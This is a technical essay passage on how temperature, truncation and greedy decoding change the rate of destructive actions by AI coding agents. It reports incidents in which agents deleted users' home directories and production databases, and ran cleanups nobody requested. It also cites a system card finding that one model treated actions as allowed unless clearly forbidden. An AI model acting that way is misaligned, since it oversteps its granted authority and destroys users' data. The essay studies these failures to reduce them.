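Top-k and min-p have no comparable limit on how much rescaling can raise the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the sum of the kept probabilities can vary wildly from step to step under top-k. If the 40 most probable tokens have a combined probability of 20%, rescaling makes each five times as likely.

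Min-p can do worse by making a destructive action certain. Suppose the model behind the agent with the broken folder gives 30% to deleting the folder and starting over, and 2% to each of 35 ways of beginning a repair. Min-p 0.1 sets the floor at 3%, which removes all 35 repairs and raises the deletion to 100%. Top-p 0.95 keeps 33 of the repairs, so the deletion rises only to about 31%. This min-p rule does best against a single unlikely token, but it does worst here because it compares each token with the most probable one and doesn't account for the combined probability of the tokens it rejects.

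### Other commands with the same effect

An agent can still delete files after the sampler cuts `rm`, because `find`, `git clean` or a line of Python can do the same damage. These commands start with different tokens, so truncation can remove one and keep another.

In the four-token example, top-p 0.95 removes `rm` but raises `python` from 84.37% to 88.08%. Suppose the total chance of a destructive action at this step is 0.0001, with 0.00006 from `rm` and 0.00004 from Python scripts that happen to contain a deletion. Top-p eliminates the `rm` portion and raises the script portion by 4%, to about 0.000042, if it removes no tokens within the scripts. The total therefore falls by a little more than half.

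Whether top-p also catches the scripts depends on the text inside them. A script that tidies up old results may reach a line where a deletion is the natural next thing to write. At that point the dangerous token may have 30% or 90%, and no usual setting will remove it. The choice of `python` was never unlikely, and neither was the deletion once the script had got that far. (Forbidding particular commands outright is a different kind of control, and it has to deal with the same variety.)

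### Whether temperature comes before truncation

So far the sampler has worked at T = 1. At other temperatures it also rescales the logits, which it can do before or after cutting the list. The order can change which tokens top-p and min-p keep, because both methods use the probabilities, which change with temperature. It makes no difference for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking.

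In the earlier example, a harmless token has probability 0.9998, a destructive one has 0.0001, and 100,000 junk tokens share the remaining 0.0001. If the sampler applies T = 1.5 first, the junk tokens' combined probability rises to 0.09 and the harmless token's falls to 0.907. Top-p 0.95 then keeps the harmless token, the destructive token, which ranks second, and about 45,000 junk tokens. If the sampler truncates first, top-p keeps only the harmless token, so temperature has no effect.

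Cooling reverses the advantage, so applying temperature before truncation is safer. At T = 0.7, each 10% choice in the staged deletion drops to 4.2%, which leaves the harmless token with 95.8%. Top-p 0.95 then removes the dangerous token, and the deletion becomes impossible. If the sampler truncates first, the harmless token has only 90%, so top-p keeps both tokens and cooling only makes the deletion rarer.

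| Destructive action, with top-p 0.95 | T | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token of 0.0001, with junk tokens | 1.5 | 0.21% | 0 |
| Four choices of 10% | 0.7 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four choices of 10% | 1.5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The power rule for odds implies that applying min-p 0.1 after a temperature T cuts exactly the same tokens as applying min-p with a fraction of 0.1^T before it. The effective fraction is 0.01 at T = 2 and about 0.2 at T = 0.7. Junk tokens don't affect the min-p cutoff, so in the junk example min-p 0.1 keeps removing the destructive token up to about T = 4. But at low temperatures, min-p also removes useful self-corrections. At T = 0.5 the effective fraction is 0.32, and a model that would have written "Wait" 20% of the time after a wrong conclusion can no longer write it.

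Inference engines, the programs that run a model and contain its sampler, apply temperature and the truncation filters in different orders. vLLM, a widely used engine, applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, according to its documentation. mistral.rs also starts with temperature, according to its *Sampling parameters* page. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applies temperature after the filters by default. Debian's manual page for its server, *llama-server*, lists top-k, top-p and min-p ahead of temperature, with defaults of 40, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.8, and the operator can change the order. Under those defaults, all three filters keep the 10% tokens of the staged deletion, so only the cooling to 0.8 lowers its chance, to about 1.3 in 100,000.

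An operator may also be using settings that nobody on the team chose. According to SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, the engine by default takes several sampling values from a configuration file that comes with the model. Switching models can therefore change the truncation even if the operator's code stays the same.

At high temperatures, the quality of the text depends heavily on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. When Roush and colleagues applied temperature first, raising it from T = 1 to T = 2 increased the median number of tokens kept from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p 0.9, and from 1 to 14 for min-p 0.1. When they truncated first, writing quality with min-p stayed normal up to T = 3. With top-p it recovered only partly, because at the steps where top-p keeps the most tokens, it already lets in much of the low-probability tail at T = 1.

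At ordinary temperatures, an accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the difference between applying temperature before truncation and applying it after. La Rosa tried both orders at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy changed by at most 4 points. Any change at 1.0 is noise, because the two orders are the same procedure at that temperature. Each test had 50 questions with three answers to each, which is too few to detect a difference in how often a one-in-ten-thousand event occurs.

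Some newer rules, including top-nσ and the rule in *Min-k Sampling* (2026), keep the same tokens at any temperature, so it doesn't matter whether temperature is applied before or after them. Min-k sorts the logits, divides the drop between each pair of neighbours by its position in the list, and normally cuts where the result is largest. Temperature scales all the drops by the same factor, so the cut stays in the same place. On the staged deletion, though, min-k does no better than top-p. It keeps both the 90% and the 10% token whenever the third most likely token is below about 0.12%, and the chance of the action at T = 1 is again about 0.0001.

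## Why greedy decoding fails when the destructive action is the top choice

Every truncation rule keeps the most probable token, and greedy decoding always picks it. If that token leads to the deletion of a customer database, greedy decoding deletes the database every time, while plain sampling would sometimes do something else. An operator who sets the temperature to zero therefore relies on the agent rarely reaching a state in which the most probable token leads to deletion.

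### The overall rate as a sum over states

Let d(s) be the share of an agent's steps that start from state s, and let q_T(s) be the chance of a destructive action in that state at temperature T. The overall rate per step is

R(T) = Σ_s d(s) · q_T(s)

The overall deletion rate is the sum of the contributions from each state. A state that comes up once in a thousand steps and leads to a deletion 2% of the time contributes 0.001 × 0.02, or two in 100,000.

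Greedy decoding always takes the same action from a given state, so q_0(s) is either 0 or 1. The zeros drop out of the sum:

R(0) = Σ d(s), over the states in which the destructive action ranks first

Under greedy decoding, the agent takes a destructive action whenever it reaches a state where that action is the top choice, so the rate depends on how often it reaches such states. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but deletions will still look random to the operator, who can't predict which folders, requests and error messages the agent will come across.

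The frequencies d(s) also depend somewhat on the temperature, because an agent's state includes text it sampled earlier. The examples below hold them fixed.

### Three agents with the same rate at T = 1

Suppose three companies each measure their agent at T = 1 and find one destructive action per 10,000 steps. The agents differ in where the risk comes from:

- In case A, every state gives the destructive action a probability of 0.0001.
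- In case B, one state in 6,000 gives it 60%, and the other states give it practically nothing.
- In case C, one state in 4,000 gives it 40%, and the other states again give it practically nothing.

If a single token decides the action and has one harmless alternative, the odds rule gives the rate at any other temperature. In case B, for example, the odds of the destructive action in the dangerous state are 1.5 to 1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. Dividing that by 6,000 gives 1.15 destructive actions per 10,000 steps.

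| Destructive actions per 10,000 steps | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.01% in every state | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 21.5 |
| B: 60% in one state in 6,000 | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C: 40% in one state in 4,000 | 0 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.08 |

Case A is spread risk, where the destructive action has a tiny probability in very many states. Cases B and C are concentrated risk, where it has a high probability in a few rare states. Raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 1.5 changes the spread risk by a factor of about 200,000. It changes the rate in case B by about a fifth, in the opposite direction.

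So the rate of destructive actions at one temperature doesn't determine the rate at another. If the three companies each start 1,000 runs a day, with 200 steps per run, each expects about 20 destructive actions a day at T = 1. With greedy decoding, two of them expect none and the company in case B expects 33 a day.

Cases B and C are also hard to tell apart by sampling, because their rates stay fairly close at all three sampling temperatures in the table. Only greedy decoding separates them completely. It switches from never taking the destructive action to always taking it when that action's probability passes 50%. If the destructive action has a 49% probability in one state in 5,000, the rate is 0.98 per 10,000 at T = 1 and zero under greedy decoding. At 51%, the rates are 1.02 and 2. A reworded instruction or a small model update could easily move a probability by two points, so a greedy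 agent that has been safe in some situation for months can start failing there every time.

With only one alternative, greedy decoding can at most double the rate measured at T = 1, because an action that ranks first must have a probability of at least 50%. With more alternatives the increase can be larger. Take the agent with the broken folder, whose model gives 30% to deleting the folder and 2% to each of 35 ways of beginning a repair. Suppose the deletion would destroy something valuable and the agent meets this state once in 3,000 steps. That again makes one destructive action per 10,000 steps at T = 1. The rate rises to 2.9 at T = 0.5 and to 3.3 under greedy decoding, and it falls to 0.5 at T = 1.5. (Experimenters have seen violations fall as the temperature rose in at least one real model.)

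Most deployed agents probably carry both kinds of risk, and then the safest temperature may lie somewhere in the middle. Suppose half of the one-in-ten-thousand rate at T = 1 comes from a probability of 0.00005 in every state, and the other half comes from one state in 12,000 with a probability of 60%:

| T | Destructive actions per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 |
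| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Greedy | 0.83 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 removes nearly all of the spread risk. Lowering it further mainly makes the model more likely to delete in the state where deletion is already the top choice. The best setting in this example is therefore about 0.7, but that depends entirely on the invented numbers. If deletion had a probability of 40% instead of 60% in the dangerous state, greedy decoding would be best.

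### When several tokens decide the action

In the cases above, a single token determines the action. When several tokens determine it, choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable action, which can reverse the results for both B and C.

In case C, the deletion has a probability of 40%. If it depends on two choices in a row, each with a probability of 63.2% against one harmless alternative (0.632 × 0.632 ≈ 0.4), the dangerous option ranks first both times. Greedy decoding therefore always selects the deletion, and the rate rises to 2.5 per 10,000 steps instead of falling to zero.

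In case B, suppose the next token has a 40% chance of being `python`, 30% of being `rm` and 30% of being `find`. Both `rm` and `find` lead to the deletion, while `python` leads to a harmless script. The deletion has a total probability of 60%, but it never happens under greedy decoding, which always picks `python`.

Greedy decoding can take a destructive action that sampling would rarely produce. If an action depends on thirteen choices, each with a probability of 51% against a single alternative, its total probability at T = 1 is 0.51¹³, or about one in 6,300. Few operators would see it in testing at that temperature. Greedy decoding picks the 51% option all thirteen times, so the agent performs the action every time it reaches that state.

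For an agent that reasons before it acts, the "top choice" has to mean the action it takes when it decodes both its reasoning and its action greedily. How often an action comes up at T = 1 is only a rough guide to whether it is the top choice. If testers know which state to test, they can find the top choice there with a single greedy run, although small numerical differences between runs can change the result.

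### Why the same mistake repeats

When risk is concentrated, failures come in groups. Suppose a popular project template contains a misleadingly named folder, and a thousand copies of an agent encounter it in the same week. In case A, there is about a one-in-ten chance that one of the thousand copies deletes it. If the state is the dangerous one from case B, about 600 copies delete the folder at T = 1, and all thousand delete it under greedy decoding. In case C, about 400 copies delete it at T = 1, and none do under greedy decoding.

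When a destructive action is the model's top choice, the cause is usually something in the text. Suppose a folder named `old_tmp` holds the only copy of last year's invoices, but the agent has read nothing that indicates this. Deleting the folder during a cleanup is then a sensible continuation. Sampling more carefully from the same probabilities can't correct the model's poor judgement or supply a fact it lacks.

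This is also why retrying from the same state helps so little. Suppose the software around the model blocks a dangerous command and requests another without adding anything to the context. At T = 1, an agent in case B's dangerous state needs 2.5 attempts on average to produce a harmless command, while a greedy agent proposes the same deletion every time. Majority voting among several samples has a similar weakness, since most of the samples are wrong. A change to the state can break the loop, such as an error message explaining that the folder holds invoices.

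Repetition has one use, which is identifying the kind of risk after an accident. An operator who has saved the state can restart the model from it repeatedly, with simulated tools, and count the deletions. Twenty restarts are enough for these examples. In case A, all twenty would almost certainly be harmless. In case C, about eight would end in a deletion, and the chance of seeing none is one in 27,000.

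The operator needs to restart the agent from before the reasoning that led to the deletion, and to try several starting points if the mistake could have entered at an earlier step. If the agent that mistook an old database for a leftover restarts from a point after it wrote down that mistake, it will delete the database nearly every time, and a rare mistake will look like the agent's usual behavior.

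### The GPT-5.6 file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. A day later Sol, the largest of them, deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Shumer had been using Codex in Ultra, a highly autonomous mode. During a cleanup task, a sub-agent (an agent that handles part of a job for the main one) reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the process, but much of the data was already gone.

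Three days after Shumer's post, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his production database. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, his screenshot showed the agent's statement that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the database tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and many empty a database first so that each test starts from a known condition, which is harmless on a test database.

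A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol had finished his task correctly and then begun a cleanup he had not requested. According to eWeek, a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups.

On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, published the results of an investigation into "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that the deletions most often happen when users have turned on full access mode and run Codex without its sandbox or auto review. The model then tries to override the `$HOME` variable to define a temporary directory and, by what Sottiaux calls "an honest mistake", deletes `$HOME` instead.

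The variable `$HOME` holds the path of the user's personal folder, and programs read it to decide where to keep settings and caches. To test a program without touching those files, developers often point `$HOME` at an empty scratch folder, run the test and delete the scratch folder afterwards. This is dangerous because `$HOME` can now mean either the disposable scratch folder or the personal folder, which holds nearly all the user's files.

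Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the exact sequence of commands, but the trick can go wrong because an override often lasts only for one command or one shell session. If the agent sets `$HOME` to the scratch folder in one tool call and runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in another, the second call may start a new session in which `$HOME` has its original value. The command would have been correct while the override was in effect. Deleting `$HOME` is the natural last step of the procedure, so the model may well give the command a high probability.

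The other conditions in the statement concern what happens after the model has written the command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system by default confines Codex to a sandbox, typically the current project folder, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes a further check, auto review, as a feature for detecting and blocking such risky actions. With full access and no auto review, none of these checks can stop the command before it reaches the files.

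This adds a factor to the sum over states. The rate of actual damage is

Σ_s d(s) · q_T(s) · h(s)

where h(s) is the chance that the surrounding software lets the command through. In an article on the deletions, Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, notes that every deletion reported by then had happened in full access mode with no sandbox. That says a good deal about h and very little about q. The model may write the same command just as often inside a sandbox, where it fails and no one posts about it.

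OpenAI's first response dealt mainly with permissions and instructions. Techzine reports that the company was changing the developer message, a set of instructions the model receives with every task, and steering more users toward safer permission settings. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in the unprotected mode. The company promised a post-mortem within days.

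Two second-hand accounts suggest that the fixes had arrived by 20 August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI has closed one way users could enter full access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction to Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and more reinforcement learning (training through rewards and penalties) against destructive actions.

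Neither account mentions a change to temperature or truncation. The instruction about `$HOME` changes the state, the added training changes the logits, and the checks and permission changes lower the chance that a bad command runs. All of these can work even when the destructive action is the model's top choice. Checking the target should be particularly effective in a case like Shumer's, because the reported command contained the full path of the home directory.

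### Whether the deletions were concentrated risk

OpenAI found the same mistake in several reports, at a point in a procedure where the wrong command looks almost exactly like the right one. This pattern fits a risk concentrated at particular steps. If the deletions had come from very unlikely tokens scattered across all of Codex's work, the mistakes might have varied more.

OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models reports that Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 did in simulated coding sessions, although the absolute rates were low. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to the model treating actions as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited them. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts explains part of the increase, and it observed stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence.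 Reading instructions this permissively would make destructive actions likely in particular kinds of states, such as the one in which Sol cleaned up the wrong three virtual machines, killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code.

OpenAI had also changed the instructions that come with the model. It deployed earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without it. In OpenAI's test of whether an agent can finish a task without overwriting changes that testers have inserted, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. The test covers edits to a project rather than home directories, so it is unknown whether the old prompting would have prevented the July deletions.

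None of this is conclusive, because risk spread across many runs can also produce a recurring mistake if one slip is much easier to make than the others. Suppose the model overrides `$HOME` in 100,000 runs. If the wrong deletion has a one-in-10,000 chance in each of them, users lose about ten home directories. They also lose about ten if it has a 50% chance in 20 of those runs and practically none in the rest. The reports would look the same in both cases, but lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would prevent nearly all of the deletions in the first case, if a single token decides them, and none in the second.

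Restarting the model from the states before the deletions would distinguish case A from case B, and OpenAI already has most of what this requires. For the GPT-5.6 system card, it ran the same kind of simulation as it later did for GPT-6 Astra, with both GPT-5.5 and Sol continuing each session. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original codebase and records of earlier tool calls. When a judge model was asked to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the published results are averages over many starting points, which can't separate the two cases. Without published resampling from the states before the July deletions, concentrated risk remains a plausible explanation that nobody outside the company can confirm.

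The other two user reports fit this pattern less well. Lemos lost a database to a test suite and did not mention `$HOME`. Kudish's files were in his home directory, but the reported cause was a bad path passed to a sub-agent. Both losses could reflect a different kind of concentrated risk, such as in states where a test configuration points at a live database, or they could be isolated accidents.

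Later complaints are even harder to interpret. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports that the contents of a friend's Documents folder disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used Codex on a Mac. The friend had not turned on full access, and the session log contains no command that deletes or moves the folder. If the log is complete, the model may not have chosen the deletion, in which case no decoding setting would have mattered. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, another user, lasertiger, blames the newer gpt-6-sol for more than $10,000 of damage. This is one person's account, and the cause of the damage is not established.

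### PocketOS and the explanations agents give

A single incident gives little evidence of whether a destructive action was the model's top choice or a rare sample. One example is the deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, from founder Jer Crane's account, that the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the cloud provider Railway. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to pick up a car.

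The GPT-5.6 deletions share a pattern, but PocketOS is a single event, and we can't tell from the empty database whether the command had a probability of one in ten thousand or 95%. Crane instead emphasized that the industry connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the safeguards.

The agent's later statement, which the article's headline calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data. When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model generates its answer from text that now includes the deletion and the upset question. That text shows which command ran, but not how probable the command was or which alternatives came close. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation after any deletion, whether the command had been by far the most probable choice or a rare draw. The word "mistakenly" in Lemos's screenshot is weak evidence for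 the same reason.

Reasoning that the model wrote before the command is better evidence, because the command's probability depended on it. A command log is better still for establishing what happened. In December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, the user gave the log to Claude, whose reply, quoted in Willison (2025), identified the line `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item, `~/`, means the entire home directory, and anyone who can read the log can check this without trusting the model. The log doesn't show whether `~/` was a one-in-ten-thousand slip after three correct folder names or the model's first choice at that point. Finding out would require restarting the model from the text just before the command.

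## Temperature zero over a long agent run

Under greedy decoding, an agent that starts from the same state should always take the same action. On most servers it doesn't, because the logits vary slightly between requests. The decoding setting also affects how often an agent reaches each state, which the sum over states treated as fixed. An operator who relies on temperature zero for a long run has to account for both effects.

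### Why the same text can give different logits

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that to 1,240. A test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in many random orders and produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

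Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and every result was identical to the last bit. The company found that a popular explanation for why language models' outputs vary at temperature zero is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, outputs vary because the GPU divides the long sums behind a model's logits among its cores, which finish in an unpredictable order.

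The order of the additions does change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software often splits each sum into parts and combines them at the end. The rounding then happens at different points, and the logits shift slightly. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control.

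A slight shift in the logits can change which token greedy decoding picks only when the top two are nearly tied. At most steps, the top token is far ahead. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8.

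The company then replaced the GPU programs, known as kernels, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Prefix caching can also change the output, even when the server is handling no other requests. The server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it later, which changes how many tokens the model processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this by sending requests one at a time. Caching matters for agents because each step resends the whole history with a little added at the end. Whether the server still has the earlier part saved may depend on how busy it has been.

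Operators can get exact repetition, but it slows inference. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with improved batch-invariant ones. SGLang has adopted the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs exact repetition can slow every request in its batch, cutting total output by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve the feature for debugging and verification. The newer *CoRun* (2026) system gets identical outputs by controlling the sizes of the computations instead of replacing every kernel. It produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference, and works best when all requests need exact repetition.

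Greedy runs can repeat exactly in a controlled setup, as they did in an experiment with clinical agents, but people who call a commercial model over the internet should assume theirs won't.

### A destructive action in a near-tie

If the two continuations at the 103rd token had been a harmless command and a deletion, 8 of the 1,000 runs at temperature zero would have deleted something. That rate is 80 times one in ten thousand, though it applies only to that one state.

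How close the tie must be depends on the size of the numerical shifts. Suppose they change the gap between the two logits by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. (The real size varies with the model and the hardware.) The chance that greedy decoding picks the destructive token is then:

| Average lead of the harmless token, in logits | Destructive token at T = 1 | Destructive token under greedy decoding |
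|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 50.2% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 49.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.037 | 49.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 48.8% | 0.00003% |

At temperature zero, the chance of choosing a destructive token therefore rises steeply but continuously as the probability the model assigns to it passes 50%. A token assigned 49.1% still has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being chosen, while one assigned 45% has practically none.

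A token with a probability of 0.0001 is 9.2 logits behind the top token, more than 900 times the typical shift in this example, so rounding will never put it first. Temperature zero therefore still prevents the agent from sampling such an unlikely token by chance.

Rounding hardly changes the chance of that accident at higher temperatures either. If two tokens share all the probability at T = 1, shifting the gap between them by e changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)e. For e = 0.01, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.0025, and a probability of 0.0001 changes by about 0.000001. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations across several models, GPUs and batch sizes and found that they were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

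Near-ties probably don't raise the average rate of destructive actions by much. Rounding can make an agent delete something when the deletion ranks a close second, but it can also make the agent avoid a deletion that ranks narrowly first. Over many states, the two effects should roughly cancel. However, one safe run at temperature zero doesn't guarantee that the next run on the same task will be safe.

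Batch-invariant kernels restore part of the guarantee, because a greedy agent then does the same thing whenever it sees exactly the same text. But the text is rarely identical, and even a different date in a file listing is enough to shift the logits. The tools add more variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that live databases, clocks and timeouts can make the same command return different results, whatever the sampler does.

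### How early two greedy runs separate

Almost all near-ties are between harmless tokens, such as two ways to begin a sentence. But choosing one instead of the other can still lead the agent towards a state in which a deletion is likely.

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how quickly runs of the same task diverge. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check whether the agent's repair works. They built six agents by combining three models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each agent attempted every task ten times at the temperature its model's developer suggests and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 runs.

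With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's runs first differed at a median of token 5 at T = 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at T = 0.6 and token 32 at temperature zero. Temperature zero therefore delayed the first difference by only a few dozen tokens, and for both models the median was still within the first 1% of the run.

Two greedy runs of the same task can diverge at a single token and end differently. In one pair, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a popular web framework, steps through the pages of a long list. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first then searched one particular file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first run failed because it ended with new code in the wrong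 place, which broke the file's syntax, while the second solved the task.

A cleanup task could split in the same way. One wording leads the agent to list a folder's contents before deleting it, and the other leads it to delete the folder immediately. The chance of losing the folder at temperature zero is then the chance that rounding leads to the second wording, which can be anything from zero to one.

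The differences were also large enough to show up in the scores. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in its ten greedy runs. The standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. It would have been about 1.9 points if every task had independently had the same 22.3% chance of success. None of the six agents had a smaller spread at temperature zero than at the suggested temperature.

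Across five greedy runs, Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved about 60% of the tasks at least once, compared with 35.4% in an average run. This 24.9-point gain was the largest in the experiment, even though repeating a run at temperature zero should in theory change nothing. Destructive actions could vary just as much across greedy runs, but Bjarnason and colleagues counted solved tasks rather than deletions.

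### What greedy decoding did to the solve rate

Temperature zero also changed the average, and for one model it changed it drastically:

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
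| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, far more than the run-to-run spread. Devstral-2 hardly changed, but it started at T = 0.2, which is already close to greedy decoding. A choice that is 60 to 40 at T = 1 becomes 88 to 12 at T = 0.2. The result therefore doesn't show how greedy decoding would compare with T = 1 for Devstral-2.

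DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B after further training for coding by reinforcement learning. With R2E-Gym, it solved many more tasks than the original model at the suggested temperatures but fewer at temperature zero, possibly because reinforcement learning improves a model on text it sampled itself, so its skill may depend on some randomness. The KTH experiment didn't test this explanation.

An agent that fails more often probably spends more of its steps dealing with error messages, broken builds and half-finished repairs. If destructive actions are more common in those states, lowering the temperature to make each choice safer also puts the agent in dangerous states more often.

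### Loops

Greedy decoding can keep a model from finishing by making it repeat itself. Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to nine open reasoning models, with 20 attempts per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30 consecutive units of text at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose.

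Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, the looping rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Models also looped more on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

One cause of repetition is that lowering the temperature can make an easy, well-learned step more likely than several harder ones combined. Pipis and colleagues describe another cause, which doesn't require a hard step. When several next steps are about equally good, small errors in training make the model slightly favour one of them, and it favours the same one whenever a similar decision comes up. Greedy decoding then picks that step every time. In one of their examples, a model made a mistake while counting multiples of 22,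 reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times.

Loops also become harder to escape as they continue, because each repetition in the context makes another more likely, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains. Suppose the probability of repeating at T = 1 is 60% the first time, then 80%, 90% and 95%. The probability that the model is still in the loop after four rounds is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 41%. It rises to 64% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Sampling helps most in the early rounds, when another repetition is least likely. According to *DTS* (2025), reasoning models that have begun to repeat themselves seldom escape, and they use up their whole token budget without giving an answer.

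Raising the temperature to a high level stops small models from looping but doesn't fix the cause. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap because the small models still need much longer answers than the larger model they learned from.

These experiments concern text, whereas an agent also receives tool results, which can break a loop by adding new information. But the same failing command often returns the same error, so the loop can continue. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found at least three identical tool calls in a row in 12.4% of one model's samples, often followed by the model giving up. This count doesn't link the loops to a low temperature.

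### Developers' advice against low temperatures

Several model developers advise against temperatures near zero. Qwen's *Quickstart* recommends 0.6 for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and says in capital letters not to use greedy decoding because it can cause worse performance and "endless repetitions". DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1, also to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text.

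Recommended temperatures are higher for newer models. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving all Gemini 3 models at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. According to Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's V4 Pro, DeepSeek also recommends 1.0 for that model. Together AI adds that lower temperatures can make the reasoning collapse. Some models no longer accept a temperature setting at all.

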